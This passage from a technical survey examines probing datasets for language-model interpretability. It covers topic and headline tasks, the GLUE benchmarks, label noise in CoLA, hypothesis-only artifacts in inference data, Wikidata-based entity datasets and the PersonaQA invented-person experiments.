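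Pecher and colleagues found that probes on the lower layers were already quite accurate on AG News and SST-2, whereas MMLU needed more processing. One would expect this if topic depends mostly on vocabulary, though a model could also form a real topic concept in its lower layers.

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs items whose words suggest a different topic from their actual one. A report on a football club's share sale, for example, is a business story full of football words. Separate stories about one technology company's earnings and its products would test the border between Business and Sci/Tech. AG News surely contains such items, but probably too few to affect the average much.

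Karvonen and colleagues found that latents did much better on average in SAEBench's sparse probing tasks than the same number of raw activation values, which scored only 0.65 in Gemma-2-2B. This is some evidence that models generally represent the labelled concepts compactly, but the length latent above shows why it isn't proof for any particular topic.

### Headlines, from names to editors' choices

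Gurnee and Tegmark collected 28,389 New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020, all from desks that cover current events. Some headlines contain clues to their date, such as the words "Socially Distanced" in "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj", which suggest 2020. A linear probe on Llama-2-70B explained 75% of the variance in publication date, compared with 56% for the 7B model. Adding a full stop after each headline and probing the activation there noticeably improved the results, perhaps because the model gathers information about a sentence at its end.

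Kantamneni and colleagues turned these headlines into five yes/no tasks, on Trump, Obama, China, Iran and the front page. A last-token probe scored an AUC of 0.987 for Trump and 0.991 for Iran. A probe with access to every token scored 1.000 and 0.996, which would be expected if the label depends on a name that may come early in the headline.

The Obama task is to predict whether a headline appeared during Obama's presidency. The Trump task has no stated definition, but it probably concerns the name instead. The best latents for the two tasks differ. If both tasks concerned presidencies, their labels would be nearly opposite, because the two presidencies cover almost the whole period, and the same latent should do best on both. A perfect score would also be surprising for a label that depends on publication date.

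The Iran task requires little more than noticing the word "Iran", but no name gives away the answer in the front-page task. The headline about Sebelius's resignation from the Cabinet made the front page and "MI5 References Emerge in Phone Hacking Lawsuit" did not, although both sound like serious political news. A probe that did well on this task would have picked up something about what editors consider important, or about the kinds of story the paper favours. Kantamneni and Engels write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the study, that they included hard tasks like this one to avoid a street-lighting effect, which means searching only where it is easy to look.

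## The GLUE tasks

Vocabulary is often enough to predict the topic of a news item, but it is less useful for many of the tasks in the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. The best-documented dispute over whether a probing dataset's labels are correct concerns one of the GLUE datasets.

### What GLUE was for

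Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed *GLUE* to reward general knowledge of English, at a time when most language systems handled a single task and did badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. They chose nine existing datasets, some with hundreds of thousands of training examples and others with a few thousand or fewer. They expected a model to do well on the small ones only if it used what it had learned elsewhere.

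Developers upload their models' answers to a website, which scores each task and averages the results. The test labels for four of the datasets are private, and the site accepts only two submissions a day, to keep developers from tuning models to the test items. GLUE places no limits on a model's design, and developers may retrain all of its weights on each task, so a GLUE score measures what the model can learn to do. Probe scores instead measure what can be read from a model's existing activations.

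Seven of the nine tasks are common in probing or closely related to tasks that are:

| Task | Input | Label | Source | Training items | Class balance | Official metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | One sentence | Acceptable English or not | Linguistics books and articles | 8,500 | 70.5% acceptable | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | One sentence | Positive or negative | Film reviews | 67,000 | Roughly even | Accuracy |
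| MRPC | Two sentences | Same meaning or not | Online news | 3,700 | 68% same | Accuracy and F1 |
| QQP | Two questions | Same meaning or not | Quora | 364,000 | 63% different | Accuracy and F1 |
| QNLI | Question and sentence | Sentence contains the answer or not | Wikipedia | 105,000 | Even | Accuracy |
| MNLI | Premise and hypothesis | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Ten sources, from fiction to government reports | 393,000 | Roughly even | Accuracy |
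| RTE | Premise and hypothesis | Entailment or not | News and Wikipedia | 2,500 | Roughly even | Accuracy |

The other two are STS-B, where the label is a similarity rating instead of a class, and WNLI, a set of pronoun puzzles with only 634 training items. None of the models that Wang and colleagues tested on WNLI did better than always giving the most common answer. Kantamneni and colleagues left STS-B, WNLI and RTE out of their 113 tasks.

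CoLA's metric, the Matthews correlation, is designed for uneven classes. With $TN$ for the true negatives, it is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing scores 0. A classifier that calls every CoLA sentence acceptable has an accuracy of 70.5% and an F1 of 0.83, since F1 ignores true negatives, but its Matthews correlation counts as zero. F1 has the same problem on MRPC, where always answering "same meaning" scores about 0.81. A simple classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on averaged word vectors reached only 0.815.

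### Grammar and sentiment

Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, took the 10,657 sentences in the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) from 23 linguistics publications, mostly using the linguists' own judgements as labels. For example, "They can sing" is labelled acceptable and "many evidence was provided" unacceptable. Linguists write these examples to isolate one point of grammar, so the unacceptable sentences tend to look much like acceptable ones.

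Warstadt and colleagues removed some kinds of unacceptable sentence, including those that break only a rule taught in school (such as the ban on ending a sentence with a preposition) and those that are odd only because of facts about the world. They also replaced rare words, changing "unscrews" to "detaches" in one example. The development and test sets include sentences from six publications not used in the training set, to check whether a classifier has learned more than the habits of particular authors. This check is useful because the share of acceptable sentences varies from 57% to 85% between publications.

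SST-2 comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews that people rated for sentiment. For example, "The cast is wonderful" would be labeled positive.

A sentence's individual words predict its label much better in SST-2 than in CoLA. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on the average of each sentence's word vectors, which discards word order. It reached 80.0% accuracy on SST-2, but its Matthews correlation on CoLA was 0.0. A good probe score on CoLA is therefore better evidence than one on SST-2 that the model represents something about the sentence as a whole.

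### Paraphrase, answers and inference

MRPC, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, contains pairs of sentences that software extracted from online news, with human judgements of whether they mean the same thing. "The airline's shares fell 4% on Monday" and "Stock in the airline dropped 4% Monday" would be a positive pair. QQP contains pairs of questions from Quora, also labelled by whether they mean the same thing, such as "How can I learn Spanish fast?" and "What is the quickest way to learn Spanish?"

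Wang and colleagues made QNLI from a question-answering dataset by pairing questions with sentences from the Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer. For the question "When did Marie Curie win her first Nobel Prize?", "Curie shared the 1903 physics prize" would be a positive example and "Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize" a negative one. The negative shares more words with the question than the positive does. In half of the cases Wang and colleagues chose, the sentence most similar to the question likewise did not contain the answer. In the other half, the most similar sentence did contain the answer, but another sentence was a close second. An earlier release of QNLI had a flaw that let models solve an easier task, so results from the two versions aren't comparable.

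MNLI and RTE test inference, or judging whether one text (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Given the premise "The committee rejected the budget", the hypothesis "The committee reached a decision" is an entailment, "The budget was too large" is neutral, and "The committee never discussed the budget" is a contradiction. MNLI has two test sets, one with the same kinds of text as the training data and one with other kinds. The 113 tasks include a separate yes/no task for each of MNLI's three labels.

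RTE combines data from four annual textual entailment competitions and merges the "neutral" and "contradiction" labels into "not entailment". In one example, the premise is that the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve has died of cancer, and the hypothesis is "Christopher Reeve had an accident". Reeve did have an accident, but the premise doesn't imply it, so the correct label is "not entailment". A probe that detected only whether the hypothesis was true would get this example wrong.

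### Reading a relation from one activation

Labels in the sentiment and grammaticality tasks describe a single sentence, while labels in the other five tasks describe a relation between two texts. The order of the texts sometimes matters. In an example from Wang and colleagues, "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" does not entail "I have never seen a hummingbird", but the second entails the first.

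A linear probe can't make such comparisons itself. Suppose an experimenter runs two questions through a model separately, gets the vectors $u$ and $v$, and trains a linear probe on both. Its score is

$$s(u,v) = w_1 \cdot u + w_2 \cdot v + b$$

Now take two questions, A and B, with different meanings. The probe should give positive scores to the pairs (A, A) and (B, B) and negative scores to (A, B) and (B, A). This is impossible, because each text contributes a fixed amount whatever its partner is:

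$$s(A,A) + s(B,B) = s(A,B) + s(B,A)$$

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their simplest models by giving the classifier $[u;\, v;\, |u-v|;\, u * v]$, where the last two parts compare the vectors number by number. The classifier also had a hidden layer, so it could do much of the comparing itself.

Kantamneni and colleagues instead put the whole item in one prompt and read the activation at the last token. The probe computes only a weighted sum of that activation's values, so it can detect a paraphrase only if the model has compared the two texts or if one text alone is enough to predict the answer. In a model that reads from left to right, activations at the first text's tokens cannot contain the comparison because they do not depend on the second text.

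They also trained a probe on all the tokens together, after compressing each token's activation to the 20 directions in which activations vary most. The AUCs for some pair tasks and news tasks are:

| Task | Last token | All tokens, compressed |
|---|---|---|
| MRPC: same meaning | 0.891 | 0.761 |
| QNLI: contains the answer | 0.926 | 0.729 |
| MNLI: neutral or not | 0.856 | 0.551 |
| News item about politics | 0.978 | 0.950 |
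| Headline about Iran | 0.991 | 0.979 |

The compressed probe does nearly as well on the news tasks but much worse on the pair tasks, and on MNLI it is close to chance. We would expect this if the model stored the result of a comparison near the end of the prompt, in directions that account for little of the overall variation. The evidence is only suggestive, because compression could also remove subtle properties that have nothing to do with comparing texts.

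### Inference labels that leak from one sentence

In 2018, two groups of researchers found that a classifier could often predict inference labels correctly without seeing the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) studied MNLI and SNLI, a similar dataset that uses image captions as premises. For both datasets, crowd workers had read each premise and written one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier, which counts words and two-word phrases, on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the matched MNLI test set, the figures were 53.9% and 35.4%.

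The way people wrote the hypotheses left clues to the labels. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks while talking to two men on a loading dock. For entailment, the worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock", which replaces the details with a vaguer description. The neutral hypothesis adds a purpose, that the woman is providing for her family. The contradiction adds "not". Across the data, words like "nobody" and "never" suggest contradiction, while "because" suggests neutral. Length is also a clue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

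SNLI's instructions to workers may have encouraged some of this. They included an example that described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors", and both words became typical of entailment.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same thing with a neural network on ten inference datasets. The network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of them, including MNLI, where it scored 55.5% against 35.5%. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written on request. On one dataset that researchers had generated automatically from existing annotations, the network scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for models given both texts, so hypotheses that people did not write can also reveal the label. Neither group tested RTE or QNLI.

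Full inference models seem to have used these clues. Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into those that their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three models they tested scored 87.6% on the easy items from MNLI's matched test set and 64.1% on the hard ones. The hard set probably contains more ambiguous pairs, which may explain part of this gap.

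The AUC of 0.856 on neutral MNLI pairs does not prove that Gemma-2-9B compares premises with hypotheses, because the probe may partly be detecting the style of neutral hypotheses. An experimenter could measure this effect by deleting the premise from every prompt and retraining the probe. The published hypothesis-only accuracies are for three-class classification, so they can't be compared directly with the AUC.

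### What researchers did about it

Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting the easy items can create new clues. For example, if one removes every contradiction containing "no", the word then shows that the label must be one of the other two. They suggested balancing such words across the labels instead, and they released their hard test items.

Wang and colleagues took more care with a small diagnostic set that accompanies GLUE. They made each pair by editing real sentences as little as possible and labelled it in both directions, for 1,100 examples in all. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 32.7% and 36.4% on this set, close to chance.

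Later work tried to fix the training of inference models instead. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) proposed a way to train models to rely less on the clues, without extra data, and examined how the clues affect tests on other inference datasets. Bhullar (2023), in *Augmenting NLP data to counter Annotation Artifacts for NLI Tasks*, used altered examples to expose a bias in a model trained on SNLI, then added training data to counter it. These methods do not remove the clues from MNLI, so they offer little help to someone who downloads it for probing.

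### Where models stand now

The best model Wang and colleagues tested in 2018 averaged 70.0 on GLUE. Crowd workers averaged 87.1 after learning each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. By July 2019, the best model had reached 88.4. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calls GLUE a cautionary tale because models with near-perfect scores did much worse when researchers paraphrased or slightly altered the test items.

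Recent GLUE results mostly come from encoders, fairly small models that read text in both directions and that companies use for search and classification. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) reports an average GLUE score of 91.0 for an encoder with 380 million parameters and 91.8 for one with 1.3 billion. The original BERT, with 110 million parameters, scores 84.7. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.0 for a model with 31 million parameters.

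GLUE scores have little room left to improve. Park and colleagues found that their encoders' scores levelled off after one to two trillion tokens of training text, even though the models kept improving at predicting missing words. Shtopko and colleagues point out that in one family of encoders, each doubling in size added about four points among the smallest models, while going from 400 million to a billion parameters added only 0.8. In *Seq vs Seq* (2025), a new encoder scores 88.9 and its predecessor 88.4. Errors in the labels start to matter when differences are this small.

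### Suspect labels in CoLA

Kantamneni and colleagues found apparent labeling errors in CoLA while studying one of about a million latents in a sparse autoencoder. The latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text and separated CoLA's two classes with an AUC of 0.76. They then looked at sentences that activated the latent but that CoLA labels as acceptable. Many of these looked plainly ungrammatical, such as "He will can go".

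The researchers first noticed the problem with a sparse autoencoder, but they could have found it with an ordinary logistic regression probe trained on CoLA's own labels. That probe gave "Susan hopes herself to sleep" an 89% chance of being ungrammatical, although CoLA labels it acceptable. Both methods flagged "An example of these substances be tobacco".

One estimate of how many CoLA labels are wrong used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B to judge 1,000 random sentences. The majority vote disagreed with the label on 25%. Warstadt and colleagues had done a similar check with five linguistics PhD students, all native English speakers, who judged 200 sentences. The students' majority vote disagreed with the label on 13%.

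Sampling error is about three percentage points either way for the first figure and five for the second, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. The models probably used a different standard from the students, and the examples suggest how the standards differed.

The sentences that the models voted ungrammatical include "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did" and "I don't remember what all I said?" The first is good English, if rather literary, and linguists have often studied this way of moving the verb to the front. The second has an odd question mark, but "what all" is normal in some dialects. Linguists judge a sentence by whether native speakers could say it, while the models' votes may depend on whether it looks like edited prose.

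Warstadt and colleagues also thought that few of the disagreements were outright mistakes. They estimated that errors in scanning the original publications, which can garble a sentence or lose the mark that shows it is unacceptable, affect 1 to 2% of CoLA. They attributed the other 11 points of disagreement to missing context or dialect differences. However, linguistics students may share the habits of the linguists who wrote the labels, so their agreement might overstate how well the labels match ordinary speakers' judgments.

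Kantamneni and colleagues then tested their classifiers against the models' votes. The single latent, a probe on 128 latents and logistic regression all had about the same accuracy overall. On the sentences where the vote and the CoLA label disagreed, the single latent matched the vote most often and logistic regression least often. This doesn't show that the latent gives the correct answers, because with only two possible labels, matching the vote on those sentences is the same as disagreeing with the linguists. A latent from one language model may match the vote because it reflects a standard that the other models share. A better test would be to have native speakers judge the disputed sentences in their original context.

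### What label noise does to a score

Suppose a probe is right with probability $a$, each test label is wrong with probability $e$, and the two kinds of error are independent. The probe agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a_{\text{obs}} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

The table applies this to the estimates for CoLA, taking 2% for scanning errors, 13% for the students' disagreements and 25% for the models':

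| True accuracy | 2% of labels wrong | 13% wrong | 25% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.0% | 87.0% | 75.0% |
| 90% | 88.4% | 79.6% | 70.0% |
| 80% | 78.8% | 72.2% | 65.0% |

At a label error rate of 25%, a perfect probe scores 75% and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 70%. The formula multiplies every gap between two methods by $1-2e$, which is one half here, so detecting the same real difference takes roughly four times as many test items. If the classes are the same size, the same formula gives the measured AUC, with the true AUC in place of $a$.

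The formula assumes that errors are random and equally likely in both classes. CoLA's labels can't have 25% noise of that kind, because the students' majority judgement matched 87% of them, and with that much noise nobody's judgements could be expected to match more than 75%. Real errors tend to follow patterns. For example, a scan that drops the mark of unacceptability causes unacceptable sentences to be labelled acceptable, but never the reverse.

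Patterned errors make scores much harder to correct. With 25% of the labels wrong, the probe that is right 90% of the time scores only 65% if all its mistakes fall on correctly labelled items. If they all fall on wrongly labelled items, its mistakes match the labels and it scores 85%, ten points more than a perfect probe.

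## Datasets built from Wikidata and other lists of entities

Labels about named people and places, such as whether John McCain was a politician, are mostly less contentious than CoLA's labels for whether a sentence is acceptable English, which linguists can dispute. But it is hard to tell why a probe predicts them correctly, because the text may state the answer, the name may hint at it, or the model may have learned it in training.

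Many of these labels come from Wikidata, a free database run by the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia. Wikidata stores facts as statements, each of which gives an entity a value for some property. For example, the entity Douglas Adams has the value "writer" for the property "occupation". Each entity has its own identifier, which distinguishes people who share a name. Researchers have to attach the statements to text before using them to probe a language model, because the statements aren't sentences.

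### From a database entry to a labelled passage

For each property, such as occupation, Gurnee and colleagues listed everyone in Wikidata who had a value for it, then searched the Pile's test split for those names. They dropped names that occurred only once and kept at most three passages per name, so that no famous person could dominate the data. Each passage is at most 128 tokens long and ends with the person's name.

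| Property | Passages | Classes | Positives in each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 6,000 | Female, male | 50% |
| Alive | 6,000 | Yes, no | 50% |
| Occupation | 6,000 | Actor, athlete, journalist, politician, researcher, singer | 17% |
| Sport (athletes only) | 5,000 | American football, association football, baseball, basketball, ice hockey | 20% |
| Political party | 3,000 | Democratic, Republican | 50% |

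The 6,000 occupation passages must involve at least 2,000 people, since no name appears more than three times. The five sets yield 17 yes/no tasks but only 14 different questions, because "Is this person female?" and "Is this person male?" have opposite labels.

The probe uses activations only from the surname's tokens. The passages average about 114 tokens, so the model has usually processed a good deal of text about the person before reaching the surname. The activation can reflect any of this earlier text, but nothing that came after the name in the original document.

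Matching by name causes some errors. When several people in Wikidata share a name, Gurnee and colleagues use the one with the most recorded properties. The Pile contains many scientific papers, so a passage about the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan could get the basketball player's label.

The labels also describe the person rather than the passage. McCain died in 2018, so an article from his 2008 presidential campaign would be labeled as being about a dead person, even though it implies that he is alive. Wikidata records dates of death but has no property for being alive, so the "alive" label presumably means that nobody has entered a date of death. The six occupation classes each make up a sixth of the passages, which suggests that every passage has exactly one occupation label. Ronald Reagan was both an actor and a politician, so for a passage about him, one of these correct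 answers would count as wrong.

### Stated, guessable or remembered

A passage that ends with "the Republican senator John McCain" states both his occupation and his party. A probe that predicts these labels correctly may only be detecting the words "Republican" and "senator" a few tokens earlier, which would work even if the model had stored no information about McCain.

Other passages don't state the label but contain clues to it, such as a pronoun or first name that can reveal someone's sex. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a set of historical figures, where the question is whether "Margaret of Clisson" is male. A model with no information about her can still answer correctly from her first name. Gurnee and colleagues probed only surnames to weaken these clues, but this can't remove them, because the model has already processed the first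 name when it reaches the surname.

A model can predict some labels only from facts it learned in training. The name "Carl Sagan" doesn't indicate that he died in 1996, so a model that places his death in the right decade must have learned something about him.

Bias in Bios, the source of SAEBench's profession tasks, mainly tests whether a probe can identify an occupation from a description of someone's work. De-Arteaga and colleagues released it in 2019 with almost 400,000 short online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They found the biographies by searching for openings such as "Jane Smith is a nurse", then removed that first sentence from the input. The remaining text usually still describes the work, such as training in intensive care or years on a hospital ward. Most of the people aren't famous, so a model is unlikely to remember them, and a good score is little evidence of what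 facts the model has stored.

The profession labels also correlate with gender, because most nurses are women and most surgeons are men. De-Arteaga and colleagues built the dataset to study this correlation and found that occupation classifiers made different errors for men and women even without names and pronouns in the text.

Gurnee and Tegmark went to the other extreme and gave the model little more than a name. Besides their headlines, they collected:

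- 39,585 places around the world, such as "Caspian Sea"
- 29,997 places in the United States
- 19,838 places in New York City
- 37,539 historical figures, such as "Dante Alighieri"
- 31,321 songs, films and books, with their creators' names

The labels are coordinates for the places and years for the rest. All works of art by one creator are in either the training set or the test set, because a probe could otherwise use the date of one Queen song to predict the date of another. Names such as "Dallas County, Iowa" were rewritten as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not use the activation at the name of a state.

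Probes on Llama-2-70B did about as well when the prompt was only a place's name as when it also asked for the latitude and longitude. Their scores fell when the name was written in capitals or came after ten random tokens. The model seems to retrieve these facts whenever it recognises a name, but anything that interferes with recognition also makes the label harder for a probe to predict.

### How much a name gives away

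A name alone can contain clues about the entity. "St. Peter's Basilica" sounds Italian or at least Christian, and "Blanche of Castile" sounds medieval. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much such associations can predict by replacing the model's activations with static word vectors. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of linear probe on the result.

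These averages explained 50 to 59% of the variance in the coordinates of Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and 42 to 57% of the variance in year of death. Probes on Llama-2-7B explained 87% and 78%, respectively. The associations behind the static results can be indirect. For example, the names of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and those further west to American universities such as "purdue".

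The static scores don't come only from clues in names, though. The vector for a rare name such as "Cleopatra" is itself a summary of what people have written about her, so it contains a kind of memory. Barenholtz also tested vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish between people or places with the same name. The table compares methods on the places and people that have such a vector:

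| Representation | Variance in latitude / longitude (%) | Median error in place | Variance in year of death (%) | Median error in year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 48 / 55 | 3,480 km | 54 | 175 years |
| Vector for the Wikipedia entry | 79 / 79 | 2,448 km | 80 | 109 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 89 / 90 | 758 km | 82 | 84 years |

A fixed vector for the right person does almost as well as Llama-2-7B on year of death. The comparison favours the fixed vectors in one respect, since the experimenter selects the vector for the right person, whereas Llama-2-7B has to identify the person from the name. Llama-2-7B is far more precise than the fixed vectors on places.

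Barenholtz found that placing every item at the average position of its country explains at least 96% of the variance in the coordinates. Within countries, Llama-2-7B's predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at only 0.35. A probe could therefore score well without the model representing a map, by detecting each item's country and learning the countries' positions during the probe's own training.

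Gurnee and Tegmark had raised this possibility and tested it by leaving whole countries out of the training data. They scored each place's prediction by the share of all predicted positions that were closer to the place's true location, so random guessing gives 0.5. Leaving countries out raised the error for Llama-2-7B from 0.071 to 0.170. The probe tended to put an unseen country in the right direction but not in the right position. This is some evidence that the model represents more than a list of countries, although a model that also represented continents or regions could give the same result.

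The dispute about maps matters less for yes/no tasks. A probe that classifies places by whether they are in Florida needs only information about the state. But the same associations can reveal the state, so the probe's success doesn't prove that the model has stored information about the particular place.

### Who gets into the lists

Wikidata and Wikipedia cover some people and places much better than others, and so do the datasets built from them. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only places whose English Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years, as a rough guide to which places a model might have learned about. They warn that this skews the list towards English-speaking countries. They also noticed that the data includes far more railway stations in Britain than in any other country. A probe could therefore associate the word "station" with British coordinates.

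For historical figures, they kept up to 350 of the most famous people who died in each decade from 1000 BC to AD 2000. They judged fame by Wikidata identifier number, since well-known people tend to have early entries, but they call this measure imperfect. Even with a separate limit for each decade, only about a fifth of the figures in Barenholtz's analysis died before 1151. A high average score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model dates people from the ancient world.

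Scores also depend on how well documented the entities are. Barenholtz compared items that have a usable Wikipedia vector with items that don't. Probes of Llama-2-7B explained about 90% of the variance in coordinates for items with a vector and 70% for items without one. For year of death, the figures were 82% and 68%. Probes of Llama-2-70B explained 91% of the variance in coordinates for places around the world but only 36% for places in New York City, many of which are obscure. The model's representations may not contain the location of a particular housing block, in which case a better probe wouldn't help.

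To be included in Gurnee and colleagues' Wikidata passages, a person needs a recorded value for the property and at least two mentions in the text, and both requirements exclude obscure people. The researchers balanced some classes, such as men and women, but balancing one property doesn't balance the others. For example, American football and baseball players in Wikidata are nearly all men, so a person's sex helps predict whether they are an athlete or an actor.

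### Politicians, people and politics

In the politician example from Gurnee and colleagues, a successful probe could be relying on any of three features. The table shows how each would respond to four inputs:

| Feature | A politician's name | An actor's name | "The Democratic Party" | A random word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anything political | Yes | No | Yes | No |
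| Any person | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A dataset needs both actors and party names as negatives to distinguish a feature for politicians from one for people or one for politics. All the negatives in the Wikidata occupation set are people, so it can rule out a general feature for people but not one for politics. Politics is especially hard to rule out because writers mostly mention politicians in passages about it. Useful additions would be passages about an actor endorsing a candidate and a senator attending a baseball game, since a probe that detects politics would misclassify both.

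Results from the sport set suggest the worry is justified. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that picked out the names of particular kinds of athlete, such as basketball players. They then calculated each neuron's average activation for every token in the model's vocabulary. Most of the neurons responded to many words connected with the sport, not just players' names. The hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada instead. Many ice hockey players are Canadian, but few of the athletes from the other four sports in the set are, so the labels couldn't distinguish a neuron for hockey from one for Canada.

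A low score for a single neuron is also ambiguous. A model might have no neuron for athletes in general but a separate one for each sport, so a probe would need several neurons to find all the athletes. Or it might represent a living female footballer by combining neurons for being alive, being female and playing football. Gurnee and colleagues did find single neurons for a person's sex and for whether the person is alive.

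### Testing memory with invented people

An experimenter can test whether activations contain a remembered fact by teaching a model facts that nobody could guess. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) built the PersonaQA dataset for this purpose in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*. They were testing verbalisers, language models that receive another model's activations and answer questions about them. A verbaliser has its own knowledge, so a correct answer might come from that instead of from the activations.

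PersonaQA contains 72 invented people, each with a country, a favourite food, drink, sport and board game, and a favourite kind of music. Li and colleagues generated 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person, about 36,000 texts in all, and trained a model on them. They made three versions of the data:

- In the original version, the attributes fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
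- In the shuffled version, the same attributes are spread over the names at random, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, everything is made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

After training, the model reads only "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbaliser has to complete a sentence about the person's country. Li and colleagues tested two verbalisers based on Llama-3.1-8B. Patchscopes needs no special training and gets several attempts at each question, while LIT is trained to answer questions about activations. As a baseline, they gave a language model the name and the question but no activations. The accuracies for country were:

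| Version | No activations | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT evidently inferred countries from names instead of reading them from the model's representations. It scored 72% on the original version, but this success disappeared when names no longer hinted at countries. Li and colleagues also compared LIT's answers for the model that had learned shuffled countries with the original countries, and 94% matched.

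The target models had learned at least some of the facts. The model trained on the fantasy version completed the country correctly 86% of the time and the other attributes 50% to 92% of the time. The verbalisers' failure therefore doesn't show that the activations lacked the information.

Li and colleagues then tried an ordinary logistic regression probe on a larger fantasy dataset, with 200 people and at most ten values per attribute. They trained it on 160 people and tested it on the other 40. Its scores ranged from 18% for country to 38% for food, while guessing among ten equally common values would score 10%. With 40 test names, a score of 20% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so several of these results are hard to distinguish from guessing.

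The probe scored low for different reasons on different attributes. The target model completed only 20% of the countries, so there was little for the probe to find. But the model completed 97% of the favourite sports, and the probe got only 25% of those. It probably mattered that the probe had 160 names from which to learn 4,096 weights per class, and that it read a single layer after a sentence that never mentioned sport.

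Karvonen, Chua and colleagues got somewhat better results from verbalisers with more varied training. They rebuilt the shuffled version with 100 people and 500 texts per person. For models with public weights, their verbalisers named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without the extra training. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, they did so 35% of the time. Because these attributes can't be inferred from the names, the improvement suggests that some remembered facts do reach the activations.

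Even the models that had learned the facts had difficulty using them. They correctly answered over 80% of open questions, such as what Maria Silva's favourite sport is, but only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts, where guessing gives 50%. Training on biographies may have taught them to continue a familiar kind of sentence without making the facts available in other contexts.

Neither version of the shuffled data is well suited to testing probes. In the rebuilt version, often only three to five people share a given attribute value, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues considered too few to train a linear probe. A better design would have thousands of invented people and only two or three values per attribute, assigned at random. A probe that did well on unseen names from such a dataset could not be relying on the names' associations.

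### Neurons that respond to facts

Wikidata labels also let researchers test whether a model uses the facts that a probe finds. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on the single neurons that best predicted a person's sex, occupation or whether they were alive. They gave the model a few worked examples and had it classify people by these properties. Switching off the neurons one at a time barely changed the answers. They suggest that the model had already computed the property in an earlier layer, or that other neurons compensated for the missing one.

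Their experiments on language neurons show why a small effect is hard to interpret. Switching off a neuron for French made the smallest model, with about 12,000 neurons, 8% worse at predicting French text, but made the largest model, with about 524,000 neurons, only 0.2% worse. A similarly small change could easily go unnoticed when measuring only whether the model classifies a person correctly.

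Gurnee and Tegmark had more success with a neuron in Llama-2-7B that tracks when songs, films and books came out. They held it at a series of fixed values, rather than switching it off, while the model completed a sentence about the year of a famous work. Changing the value changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. The neuron can therefore influence the model's answer about dates, but the experiment doesn't show how much the model normally relies on it.

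## How a labelled dataset is turned into a probe task

Most probe tasks are yes/no questions. To turn a labelled dataset into one, an experimenter has to decide which texts count as negatives, how many of them to include, how much of each text to keep, which token's representation to read and how to score the result. These choices can change the score a great deal, but papers often describe them only in an appendix.

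### One class against the rest

Yes/no tasks usually come from a many-class dataset by one-versus-rest, which sets one class against all the others. AG News has four classes, so it can yield four such tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues use three, numbered 0 to 2, which in the dataset's usual order are World, Sports and Business. The fourth class, Sci/Tech, therefore appears only among the negatives. They used only yes/no tasks because researchers mostly think of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent as either on or off.

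The AG News test set has 1,900 items per topic, so the Business task has 1,900 positives and 5,700 negatives. A classifier that always answers "no" is right 75% of the time. One that always answers "yes" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot 0.25 \cdot 1}{0.25 + 1} = 0.40$$

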